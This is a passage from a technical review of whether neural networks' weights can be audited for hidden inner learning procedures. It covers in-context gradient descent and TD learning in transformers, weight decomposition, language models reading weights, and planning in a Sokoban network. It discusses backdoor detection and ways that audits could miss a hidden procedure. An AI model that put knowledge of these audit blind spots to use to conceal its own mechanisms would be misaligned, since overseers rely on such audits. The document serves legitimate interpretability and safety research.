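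Softmax caused a different problem, because a single softmax attention head, meaning one set of key, query and value weights, couldn't match a step of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer. The researchers had calculated that softmax adds an unwanted offset, which a second head could cancel, and they found this cancellation in the trained weights. Each head's key-query table only approximately matched the predicted diagonal pattern, but the entries off the diagonal had opposite signs in the two heads, so they almost vanished when the researchers added the scaled tables together.

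Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in most transformers, also worsened performance and the match with gradient descent. When inputs and targets came in separate tokens, a two-layer network had to use its first layer to copy each pair into one token, which left only one layer for learning. It took about ten times as long to train, and the researchers couldn't get it to work without softmax in the first layer.

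von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to the way language models train. Their networks learned to predict the next item in a sequence of observations from a simulated system. In the simplest case, each observation was a linear transformation of the previous one, with a new transformation for every sequence. A network could therefore predict better by working out the current transformation from the observations so far.

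With one layer of linear attention, the trained weights again matched a gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, the weights were also highly regular, with many zeros. The researchers found a formula that described each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200. Averaging the formula's weights with the trained ones barely reduced performance.

Yet von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found the formula hard to interpret as an optimisation algorithm, and couldn't connect it exactly to the one their theory predicted. This matters for anyone hoping to audit weights, because they had simplified the network themselves and described it accurately with 0.5% of the original parameters, but still couldn't tell what the network was doing.

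They turned to probes of the network's activity. If the network improves its prediction step by step, a linear probe should decode the next observation more accurately from later layers, and it did. This is fairly weak evidence, because we would expect the same from any deep network that predicts well. They used another probe to decode the current observation adjusted for how much past observations varied in each direction, which the predicted algorithm calculates as an intermediate step. This probe also became more accurate with depth and with sequence length, which is better evidence for that particular algorithm.

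For standard transformers, with softmax, layer normalisation and nonlinear layers, the evidence for the full algorithm came from running the network. The two probes gave similar results. The researchers also replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely changed performance, so those layers were behaving almost linearly. The first layer was strongly nonlinear, as expected if it copies neighbouring observations into one token.

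This is evidence against one rival explanation, that the network finds the most similar past observation and predicts whatever followed it. That method needs strongly nonlinear attention in the later layers and performs worse as the number of dimensions grows.

As sequences got longer, the prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell almost exactly like those of the predicted algorithm run for three and seven steps. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers, so the match is more convincing than if they had fitted one to the other. But all these networks were trained on artificial sequences, so the results don't show whether pretrained language models learn this way.

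Both papers call the trained transformers mesa-optimisers. Gradient descent is Hubinger and colleagues' own example of an optimiser, so the label is reasonable for a deep network that reduces its errors over several steps, but it fits poorly for a single layer that always takes one fixed step. All of these networks also learn from correct answers, which an inner RL procedure doesn't get.

### Transformers that learn by temporal differences

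The closest match for reinforcement learning is *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024). (This is not the Wang behind the bandit networks.) Their transformers estimate the future reward to expect from a state when something else chooses the actions.

Each token describes one step of experience. It holds a list of numbers describing the current state, a similar list for the next state multiplied by the discount γ, and the reward. A final token describes the state to be valued. The researchers proved that linear attention with suitable weights carries out one round of TD learning per layer, using all the steps in the context together:

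w becomes w + (α/n) × the sum of δφ over all n steps

Here φ describes the current state, w·φ is that state's estimated value, and δ is the temporal-difference error, r + γ(w·φ′) − w·φ, where φ′ describes the next state.

The earlier example of a light that comes on before a rewarded arm shows how this works. Suppose the context contains one step from the light to the arm, with no reward, and one from the arm to the end, with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the layers calculate the following.

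| Layer | Error at the light | Error at the arm | New value of the light | New value of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The arm gains value in the first layer, and some of this value reaches the light in the second. Ordinary TD learning needs repeated experience to spread value this way. The construction also keeps the prediction errors in the network's activity, in the places that initially held the rewards. An investigator could find them there, whereas the one-unit learner never holds its prediction error.

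To test whether training would produce these weights, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Four numbers described each state, so a token had nine numbers and the two tables that define the layer had 81 entries each. Theory predicts that only nine of these 162 entries differ from zero. One passes on the rewards and errors. Four equal negative entries compare states with other states, and four positive entries of the same size compare states with next states.

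Training could change every entry and used TD learning only to make the final value estimates more accurate. After rescaling, the weights, averaged over 30 training runs, closely matched the prediction.

The weights also distinguished TD learning from the residual-gradient method, which reduces the same error by adjusting the value of the next state as well as the current one. The researchers proved that the same kind of transformer could implement this method, but with eight more nonzero entries, in a part of the table that TD learning leaves empty. That part was close to zero in the trained networks, so someone who knew both predictions could tell the two rules apart without running the network.

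With only one layer, training found different weights that ignored the next state. This makes sense because every value starts at zero, so the next state's value can't affect the first round. The researchers still count this as TD learning, and their mathematics supports this. But a network that had only learned to predict the immediate reward could have the same weights, so the weights don't show which of the two the network learned. With two, three or four layers, the weights always took the full TD form.

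In-context TD learning also failed to appear when every task had the same state descriptions, or the same starting conditions and transition probabilities. Presumably the network could then store part of the answer in its weights.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues report the same overall conclusion for transformers with softmax attention and for tasks based on CartPole, a standard problem of balancing a pole on a cart. However, their exact construction is for linear attention. They proved that one-layer networks whose weights already have a certain form keep it during an idealised version of training, but not that training reaches that form.

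More importantly, these transformers don't choose actions. They learn values from reward with their weights fixed, which is an important part of an inner RL procedure, but they don't have to explore or use those values to make better choices. The bandit networks do both, but nobody predicted their weights in advance.

### Low-rank recurrent networks

Theory can also help with recurrent networks if their connections have a simple enough structure. A table of weights has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The weight from unit j to unit i is then mᵢnⱼ, so two lists, m and n, define every recurrent connection. A rank-one network of 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights, but 2,000 numbers are enough to specify them.

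Suppose such a network is linear and receives reward through a list of input weights, u:

h becomes m(n·h) + ur

Let Q stand for n·h, a weighted sum of the activity of all the units. Multiplying both sides by n gives

Q becomes (n·m)Q + (n·u)r

If n·m is 0.8 and n·u is 0.2, this is the learner from the start of the section, spread across 1,000 units. The learning rule depends only on how the lists overlap, so no single weight has to equal 0.8 or 0.2, and the activity of individual units may look unrelated to value.

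With tanh units, the overlap depends on the state again, because each unit's contribution shrinks as its activity approaches 1 or −1. But the recurrent connections can push the activity along only one direction, or two if the rank is two. So an investigator can study one or two quantities instead of 1,000, much as Ji-An and colleagues did with their tiny networks.

*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) used this approach to design networks for four tasks. The simplest was telling two kinds of input apart, and the hardest was weighing evidence differently depending on the context. Rank-two connectivity was enough for the context-dependent tasks, although individual units responded in varied and confusing ways. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the connections themselves, so they knew the structure was there.

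Ordinary training produces less tidy weights. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) examined recurrent networks trained by gradient descent with no constraint on how their weights could change. On every task studied, the change in the weights had low rank. But the final weights are the sum of this change and the random initial weights, which have full rank.

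A developer who saved the starting weights could subtract them from the final weights and study only what training added. An outside auditor with only the final weights would have to separate the learned changes from the starting weights, which is easier if the learned changes are strong. The starting weights also made training faster and affected the size and direction of the learned changes, so they aren't just noise to remove.

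The two-armed bandit would be a natural test of this approach. Recurrent networks simpler than LSTMs can also learn to exploit the correlation between the arms, but the evidence so far is behavioural and doesn't show how their connections make this possible.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (September 2026) gives a reason for caution. It analysed networks trained by reinforcement learning to keep combining new information and choose actions. A low-rank core of their connections produced the main pattern of activity. But the networks also needed higher-rank connections, which carried corrections spread across many units, to estimate locations accurately and handle unfamiliar kinds of input.

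The researchers don't know why reinforcement learning produces this combination. Because of the combination, an auditor who kept only the strongest, simplest part of the weights could describe how the network usually works and still be wrong about what it would do in a new situation.

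## Reading weights when no form is predicted in advance

Researchers could read the transformers in the last section because they had predicted which weights to look for. For most networks, including the bandit networks, nobody has such a prediction. Some researchers therefore split the weights into simple parts and try to work out what each part does. Others give the weights to a language model and ask it what the network does.

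### Splitting the weights into parts

Any table of weights is the sum of simpler tables, and there are endlessly many ways to choose them. Parameter decomposition looks for a choice where the network needs only a few of the parts for any one input. In most versions, each part is a rank-one table, which two lists of numbers define:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

When activity x enters the layer, each part calculates v·x and adds u, multiplied by that number, to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore treats v as the direction a part reads and u as the direction it writes. In a bandit network, an investigator might hope to find one part that the network needs only after pulling the left arm, to update that arm's value, and another that does the same for the right arm.

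*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), this version trains the parts to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be few in number for any one input. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, then runs the network again with only the k most important parts. Training penalises any change in the output. Each part is as large as the network's full set of weights, so 100 parts take 100 times the memory.

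The stochastic version uses rank-one parts, which take much less memory. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes, it also learns how many parts each input needs instead of fixing the number in advance. A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 0 can shrink to nothing, and penalises any resulting change in the output. A further penalty keeps the importances low.

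Random shrinking can miss harmful combinations. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so the network really uses both. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the combination that changes the output most. Their method minimises

β₁ × (change under the worst shrinking found) + β₂ × (change under random shrinking) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (frequency of use) + β₅ × (remainder)

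The β values set the balance between the terms. The frequency term discourages parts that combine several unrelated jobs. The remainder is the original weights minus the sum of all the parts.

Earlier work had applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2-small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, except the tables that convert tokens to activity and back. The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and processing a token required an average of 205 of them.

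Many of the parts had recognisable functions. For example, two parts in the second layer together detect the word "it" with a linking verb such as "is". The researchers also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions. They call this a proof of concept.

The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71 on new text, and using all the parts at full size gave 2.72. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94. That looks like a small loss, but the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The search for harmful combinations also kept finding worse ones. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and over 25 after 160, so some supposedly unimportant parts matter in combination. (Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to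 such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable.)

All three methods describe the weights, but they aren't weight-based audits in the sense used here, because they decide which parts matter by running the network on many inputs. If none of those inputs requires the network to learn from reward, every part of an inner RL procedure could get an importance of zero, and training the decomposition would do little to separate the procedure from anything else. The procedure would still be somewhere in the decomposition, because the parts and the remainder always add up to the original weights, but it could be in the remainder or in parts that look unused, where nobody would have a reason to look.

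### Layers that multiply their inputs

Bilinear layers can be analysed without data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points to 2024 work by Pearce and co-authors, who decomposed the weights of these layers directly. Each unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together:

output = (w·x)(v·x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one coefficient for every pair of inputs. Suppose the inputs are a, which is 1 if the player has just pulled a particular arm and 0 otherwise, the reward r, and the arm's current value V. A unit with w = (0.1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, −1) then calculates

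0.1a × (r − V) = 0.1ar − 0.1aV

Adding this to V gives the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.1, applied only when the player pulls the arm. An investigator can read the rule from the two coefficients without running the network or minimising anything. If training spreads the calculation over many units, adding up their coefficients for each pair of inputs still gives 0.1 and −0.1.

This only works on networks built from bilinear layers, and most language models, including the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, use other kinds. The number of coefficients also grows quickly. A layer with 768 inputs has about 295,000 coefficients for each output. If its outputs feed into a second bilinear layer, the result contains products of four inputs, with about 15 billion possible coefficients for each output. Running a recurrent bilinear network for a second step has the same effect.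 An investigator might therefore read from the weights how one reward changes the network's activity, but still have to run the network to find out what happens over an episode.

### Training a language model to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of other networks. Those networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, not counting their vocabulary table, which the reader didn't receive. Each had learned to sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The reader received each row of weights as a separate token, tagged with the table it came from. Each training step used a different network, so the reader couldn't memorise any of them.

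The researchers first tested whether the reader could compute a network's output for a given input. Its accuracy at multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped suddenly to about 92%. But when it had to compute a whole feed-forward block in one pass, with two multiplications and a nonlinear step between them, its accuracy stuck at 45%. Such a block adds its result to its input, and guessing from the input alone is right 45.1% of the time. The reader had learned to guess this way and was hardly using the weights.

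Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five passes, each with one multiplication, and used ordinary code for everything in between. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. This shows that a language model can extract exact information from weights, but the result has little direct use in an audit, because calculating a network's output for a given input amounts to running the network, which a computer can already do perfectly. The 45% plateau is more relevant, because finding a learning rule requires combining weights across several operations, and the language model couldn't do that by itself.

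The researchers also trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it had dead units or unusually large weights. They trained it on about 4,400 networks, many with deliberately added harmless flaws. They then tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. None of the training networks had a backdoor. The test set contained 50 networks with backdoors and 50 without, and the researchers used the reader's answers to give each network a suspicion score.

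The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reader reached an AUROC of 0.93 on one class of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four classes. On the single class, the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoors also flagged 20% of the clean networks, a rate Kabra and colleagues consider too high for practical use.

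A simple statistic that the researchers designed by hand did slightly better than the reader on one of the four classes in the mixture (0.93 against 0.89). But it fell to about 0.52 and 0.45 on two others, where the reader reached 0.74 and 0.77. The reader is therefore more useful to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

However, Kabra and colleagues state that the reader detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the mechanism. Another of their results supports this. When they started training from the reader that had learned to simulate networks, the AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Performance improved on one class but got much worse on two others. If the reader's detection of backdoors relied on what each network computes, learning to simulate networks should have helped more generally.

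This is a problem for finding inner learners the same way. A backdoor is added to a network that otherwise does something else, so it may leave unusual statistics in the weights. The weights of a bandit network are mainly for learning from reward, so they may look entirely normal.

### Giving a language model the weights as text

The reader in *Weight Oracles* needed special training. A blog post by Takehi and co-authors at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could read the printed weights of small networks without such training, as well as repair networks and write new ones. Two papers from November 2026 examine these claims using a different model, Claude Opus 5.5.

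*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated all eight original experiments with more attempts on most tasks, untrained networks as controls, and grading rules written in advance. The table shows the main results.

| Task | Original, GPT-6 Astra | Replication, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games, 14 of 20 attempts |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
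| Name the language of a model's training text | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text | Exact in all 3 models | Main head in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Pick the model trained to agree with users | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Repair a failing game player | 100% success | 100% and 86% success in two games |
| Improve a small language model's maths score | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |

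Only the maths experiment used the same network in both studies, so the other rows don't show which model is better. The repair and maths figures in the right-hand column are for the best edits.

Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't inventing a task for every set of numbers. But many of its answers relied partly on recall. The game-playing networks took the contents of an old console's memory as input. Claude found the memory locations with the largest weights, then matched them to published maps of what each game stores where. Kundu points out that Claude found the locations by reading weights but named them from recall.

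A network's shape could also mislead Claude. In another experiment, Kundu padded networks for four control tasks to a common size that happened to match the standard size for a lunar landing game. Claude named that game in 26 of 28 attempts. It also answered "English" every time it had to name a training language, so its five correct answers there are not evidence that it read the weights.

The copying heads are the most encouraging result for finding learned procedures. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Claude found the main copying head every time in models with about 7.1 million weights each, though it could only do calculations on the weights and couldn't run any part of the network. But researchers had already published how such heads work and which products of weights reveal them, and Claude used that analysis without being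 prompted. So this is closer to comparing weights with a known construction than to discovering an unfamiliar procedure.

Claude also did well at picking the model trained to agree with users, although the six attempts covered only three pairs of models. In all six attempts, the heads it named from the weights as the source of the difference failed Kundu's check. Claude's claims may still have been right, because they were about what the heads copied, while the check measured where the heads attended. When Claude could also see attention patterns for prompts it had written, all six heads it named passed.

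The repairs are weaker evidence for reading weights than their success rates suggest. Every successful edit added a standard textbook controller that overrode or replaced what the network had learned, and a person can add one without understanding the learned procedure.

The maths experiment replicated the original's largest claim under Kundu's rules, but not its mechanism. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. GPT-6 Astra removed an internal signal behind this repetition, while Claude changed the model's output stage. About a third of the improvement came from a change equivalent to making the model's choice of words more random. Both language models could run the small model on practice problems, so the experiment didn't test weight reading alone.

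In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) asked more directly whether Claude reads weights or recalls familiar examples. Ahmed gave Claude image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, trained on five sets of images, but no tools. The study is exploratory, with mostly one attempt per network, and Ahmed doesn't present it as a replication.

Claude was good at local arithmetic. For example, it worked out that one barely trained network had received about three updates. It was much worse at interpreting the numbers. It was 70% confident that one network classified animal photos, when the network actually classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy.

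The most useful control involved CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos whose ten classes have a well-known order. Claude noticed that the output weights separated the classes into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude used the weights to find the group in its new position, but it still named the classes from its memory of their usual order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong.

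An investigator looking for an inner RL procedure could easily make the same mistake. A recurrent network that takes its last action and last reward as inputs has the typical architecture of a meta-RL network. A language model could recognise that architecture and answer that the network learns from reward, even if training had failed.

### A test on networks that learn from reward

None of the papers cited here tests these methods on a network known to contain an inner RL procedure. The game-playing networks in Kundu's study carry no activity from one step to the next, so they could not store anything learned during a game.

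The 48-unit bandit network is small enough to read as text. It has roughly ten thousand weights, fewer than the 13,586 in each of the Atari game players that Claude read that way. An investigator could train a few hundred bandit networks and use the frozen-weight test to find which ones learn. Some would probably fail to learn without being made to fail, as happened in the Harlow task.

Failed networks aren't enough as controls, though, because a reader might only detect poor training. The investigator should also train networks that perform well without learning from reward. For example, a cue at the start of each episode could show which arm is better, so the network has to remember the cue but can ignore its rewards. All the networks should have the same inputs, including the cue, even where it carries no information.

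The reader would then receive only the weights and the wiring plan, with the inputs, outputs and hidden units unlabelled and in random order. It would have to determine whether each network learns from reward and, if so, how fast. Training some networks on stable arms and others on arms that often swap should produce a range of learning rates, which the investigator can measure by running the networks. A reader that identified the learners but couldn't estimate their learning rates might be detecting a statistical correlate, as the backdoor reader did.

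Parameter decomposition needs a different test. The investigator could train one network on episodes with and without a cue, so that it uses the cue if there is one and otherwise learns from reward. Decomposing the network with data from both kinds of episode should produce some parts that matter only for learning. Removing those parts should stop the network improving within an episode but leave its use of the cue intact.

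The investigator would then repeat the decomposition using only episodes with a cue, where the network has little need to learn from reward. The weights would still contain the inner RL procedure. If the second decomposition failed to find it, the method would, like a recording of activity, miss a procedure when the network has little need for it.

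## A Sokoban-playing network examined through both weights and activity

Researchers' fullest attempt to read both a network's activity and its weights is their work on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This network plans its moves and doesn't learn from reward as it plays, so it can't substitute for the bandit networks. But researchers have studied it since 2019, and their results show how much their reading of the weights depended on what they had already learned from the activity.

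### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without built-in planning machinery. They trained a network by ordinary reinforcement learning on 900,000 Sokoban levels. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

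The network's hidden state consists of channels, each a grid with one number per square of the level. The network uses a kernel, a 3-by-3 table of weights, to calculate the new activity at a square from the old activity at that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernel applies everywhere on the grid.

The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which uses a convolutional version of the LSTM. It has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each and makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers before each move. A later copy has 1.29 million weights, about 0.8 million of them in the final part that turns the activity into a move.

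After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A rival design with an explicit model of the game solved 84%, and a version with ordinary LSTM layers solved 74%. The DRC network also performed well on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained only on levels with four.

The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues forced the network to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The picture didn't change during the wait, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation. A planner would be expected to improve this way, but so could a set of learned rules of thumb that take several passes to settle. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, which left open what was happening inside the network.

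### Plans in the activity

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the network and probed it for two concepts. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. They got the correct answers from the rest of the episode.

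Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held at one square. These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given the same square of the picture. Adding the activity at neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

Decoding the whole grid after each tick showed the plan forming. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the early plan pushed a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, and one route later switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen. But across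 1,000 ordinary episodes, the decoded plan predicted the later moves increasingly well over 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activity along the short route, and the probe's direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with edits in random directions for comparison.

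| Layer edited | Player's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied a lot between sets of random directions. The 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore only modest evidence, but the third-layer results are strong.

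Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the activity to send a box in a chosen direction worked 49.3% of the time. Edits that would have trapped the box often failed. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

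Edits to the player's own route worked only 20.7% of the time in this test, even on the more generous count. Bush and colleagues got a different result on levels that made the player choose between two walking routes. On ordinary levels, the player's moves often follow from where a box has to go, so changing the walking plan makes little difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained it with a do-nothing move that carried a smaller penalty, it used that move more, and the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. The network had apparently learned to use these steps to gain more time to compute.

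### From labelled channels to readable kernels

Activity analysis had already shown that the network held a plan that improved over time and guided its moves. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the rule that builds this plan.

The researchers began with more activity analysis, inspecting all 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the activity marked future movements. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, which lets the network store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times. Of the other 37 channels, eight marked the next move, eight marked objects such as targets, and the researchers couldn't label the remaining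 21.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the activity in the box and player channels redirected the next move in 88.1% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probes.

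With the channels labelled, the weights between them started to make sense. Let p(x) be the activity of a "box right" channel at square x, counting from left to right. Leaving out the gates and the squashing, the researchers found kernels that do roughly this:

p(x + 1) becomes w × p(x)

Such a kernel extends a path one square to the right, away from a box. A mirror-image kernel extends it to the left, back from a target. These weights encode the game's rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels are weaker, so plans tend to run straight until something blocks them.

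Walls produce negative activity in the path channels. The same kernels carry this activity back along a path that has hit a wall, weakening the path until another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative activity positive when part of a plan was about to fade. The neighbouring part of the plan then survived in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels, but only 48.9% for the short-range channels, where negative activity also has other uses.

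One of those uses is choosing between routes. At each square, the short-range channels for different directions suppress one another through negative weights, so only the strongest direction stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The account also helped to explain why the network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger. On other large levels, the activity visibly faded as paths got longer. With an illustrative w of 0.8, the activity would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, ten squares from the box. Multiplying w by 1.2 would give 0.96, which would leave about 0.66 at the same distance. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25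 by 25.

Predicting what a change to the weights will do is a demanding test, and the account's predictions were mostly correct. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the hidden state, so something outside the path channels probably matters too. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

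The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. All had similar path-extending kernels, and most had the pattern of mutual suppression.

### Could anyone have read the weights without the labels?

Based on the description of the architecture, nearly 25,000 kernels link one hidden channel directly to another. The researchers found the clear patterns by averaging kernels between channels with the same or related labels. They also had to correct for shifts, because many channels store their map a square or two away from the real position. They found these shifts by comparing the activity with the level and with later moves. Without the labels and shifts, an investigator would have had to guess which kernels to group and how to line them up.

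Some of the work needs no recordings, though. The network's first stage of image processing is linear, so the researchers could multiply its weights together into a single kernel from the picture's colours to each hidden channel. Anyone who knows which colours stand for boxes and targets can then see which channels each one excites, and on which side. An investigator should also be able to identify the channels that drive each of the four moves from the final weights, and could try to work inwards from both ends, looking for kernels that shift activity by one square.

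In this network, that might well recover the path-extending rule. Taufeeque and colleagues already had the labels, so their results don't show whether it would. It would be much harder to work out from the weights which of two similar channels handles distant moves, because the answer depends on which gates are open during play.

The layout of this network also makes its weights much easier to interpret. The hidden state is a map of the level, so a kernel that shifts activity to the right probably represents movement to the right. The 48 units of a bandit network have no spatial arrangement, so a weight between two of them can't be interpreted until someone finds out what the units represent.

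### Search without a clear objective

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the Sokoban network as proof that there are mesa-optimisers which act in an environment. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

The evidence for search is good. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They failed to find a signal for the value of each plan and saw no sign of two plans held at once. The 2025 analysis found rival routes in the network's activity and found the weights that select between them. The search is unusual because routes compete piece by piece while they are still being extended, but the network does compare alternatives and reject some.

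The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the strength of the activity in the path channels works like a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network takes the path where it is strongest. Training penalised every step, but this strength doesn't measure path length. The network usually picks short routes because they connect first.

The researchers showed this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

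This result comes from a single level with an artificial starting state, but it fits the rest of the account. The network selects between paths through the way they spread, and nobody has found a separate part that scores finished plans. It therefore meets the search part of the definition much more clearly than the objective part. Whether it counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on whether path strength is enough to count as an objective, or whether the objective must be readable separately from the search.

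### Why planning isn't learning from reward

The network provides no evidence of an inner RL procedure. Its input is a picture of the level and does not include its rewards. The rules and the value of each target are the same in every level, so there is nothing to learn about rewards during play.

The Sokoban network gets all the information it needs from the first image and improves by computing for longer, whereas a bandit network has to pull arms to find out which one gives rewards, however long it computes.

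Sokoban and bandit networks also use memory differently. To help sort levels by difficulty, Guez and colleagues trained a smaller version of the Sokoban network whose memory they reset at every step. It still solved around 95% of the easier levels, because it could plan again from each new picture. A bandit network whose memory was reset at every step could never settle on the better arm.

A planner can also get better at an unfamiliar task while its weights stay fixed, which complicates the frozen-weight test. If an investigator saw the Sokoban network do better after a wait and didn't check whether rewards played any part, they could mistake planning for learning.

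One network could both learn from rewards and plan. If only some of the targets gave points, and the player had to discover which by trying them, the network would have to learn from its rewards where to send the boxes, then plan how to get them there. Someone who labelled only its path channels would find just the planning.

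## Looking for inner learning in large language models

Unlike the Sokoban network, a large language model can receive rewards as inputs if someone writes them into its prompt. Suppose a user asks for a program, tests it, and includes the program and its score in the next request. The weights stay the same, but the keys and values stored for the first attempt now affect every token the model produces. If the score makes the second program better, the model has learned from reward through its hidden state, as the bandit networks did.

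Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The bandit networks trained on thousands of episodes of this kind, but a language model first learns to predict text, so any such ability at that stage would be a by-product.

### Improving from rewards in the prompt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task and all their earlier attempts at it, with a number labelled "Reward" after each attempt or step. In one version, they alternated between prompting the model for something new and prompting it for the best answer it could build from its highest-scoring attempts.

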